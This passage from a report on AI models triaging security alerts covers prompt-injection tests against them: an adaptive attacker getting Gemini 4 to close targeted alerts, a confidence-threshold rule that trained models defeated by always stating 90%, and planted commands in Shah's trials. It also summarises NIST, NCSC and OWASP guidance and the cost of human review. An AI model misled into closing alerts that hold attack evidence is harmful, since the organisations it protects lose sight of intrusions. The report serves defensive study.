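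Gemini 4 also misjudged some of the first 25 attacks. Across the three periods it closed 109 alerts that contained evidence of attacks, but each of those attacks had also caused another alert that stayed open. The system spreads suspicion from one machine or account to others linked with it, so a single attack tends to produce several alerts. This redundancy also helped against the adaptive attacker, which hid none of its seven attacks from the complete system even though Gemini 4 closed the targeted alert twice. By the same calculation, the attacker's true success rate could still be as high as 41%, and the attacker was a small model with only four rounds of feedback.

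The rule about stated confidence can fail completely. Canale's trained models stated 90% confidence in every answer because all their training examples contained that number, so the rule never stopped them. The model with one round of supervised training hid 15 of the 25 attacks. A rule based on the detector's risk score doesn't have this weakness, although an attacker may be able to influence that score in other ways.

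The detectors were the system's main source of missed attacks, missing 82 of the 209 before the model read anything. They found 88% of attacks of the types their rules had been tuned on, but only 17% of other attacks. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Canale's detectors found the staged intrusion with an acceptable number of false alarms only once. The simulation had complete logs and reliable links between accounts and machines, so the 14% and 16% figures are probably more useful as a warning about small samples than as estimates for a real SOC.

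Small failure rates matter more when an attacker can keep trying. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran none of the planted commands in Shah's 160 trials, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.3%. At that rate, an attacker with 100 independent attempts would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. Shah also cites a 2025 study by Zhan and colleagues in which adaptive attacks defeated all eight defences tested. Test results are therefore convincing only if they include the number of attempts the attacker had, the feedback they received and how often they succeeded.

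### Official guidance

According to most public guidance, filters and training are not enough to stop prompt injection. NIST's 2025 taxonomy advises designers to assume it is possible whenever a model reads untrusted input. The taxonomy suggests using several models with different permissions, or letting a model access untrusted data only through well-defined interfaces.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in December 2025 that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection the way they can eliminate SQL injection. It recommends using safeguards that don't rely on the model to limit what a misled model can do.

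OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes advice on software security, ranked prompt injection first in its 2025 list of risks for applications that use language models. Its recommendations include keeping permissions to a minimum, clearly marking outside content, requiring human approval for high-risk actions and regularly testing with simulated attacks.

None of these documents was written mainly for SOCs, where the untrusted input is often the evidence itself. Their advice on permissions still applies well, but their advice on human approval is harder to follow because a SOC usually bought the model when its staff already had too much to review.

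### The price of caution

Canale estimated the effects of human review by simulating the response to 73 attacks. When a person reviewed every alert, the SOC contained 32 attacks with a median delay of 28.7 minutes, and staff carried out 76 reviews a day. When the model could isolate machines and accounts and close alerts by itself, the SOC contained 17 attacks with a median delay of 8.9 minutes, and staff carried out 6 reviews a day. At ten minutes per review, staff would spend almost 13 hours a day on reviews in the first case and one hour in the second.

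The two delays aren't directly comparable, because the automatic system contained fewer attacks and may have handled the easier ones. The delay for human review also depends on assumed working hours. Automation saved most of the staff time but left 15 more attacks uncontained. Two of its 16 daily actions targeted legitimate activity, such as an engineer responding to an incident. Requiring 95% confidence instead of 80% reduced this to 1.3 of 14 daily actions.

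The system that restricts the model in advance would also leave analysts with about 91 case files to open each day. Only 4.7 of these would contain no attack, but that is because the simulated company suffered about 49 attacks a day, far more than any real organisation with 200 staff. In a real SOC, most of the files would be false alarms. Canale suggests merging related files into a single incident, but did not build this.

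Canale concludes that automatic action suits only a narrow set of cases where confidence is high and a mistake would do little damage. Isolating one laptop might qualify, since staff can reconnect it within minutes. A typical review took 28.7 minutes, long enough for an intruder to steal a lot of data, so a SOC that requires approval for all other actions also has to decide who will be on duty overnight to give it.
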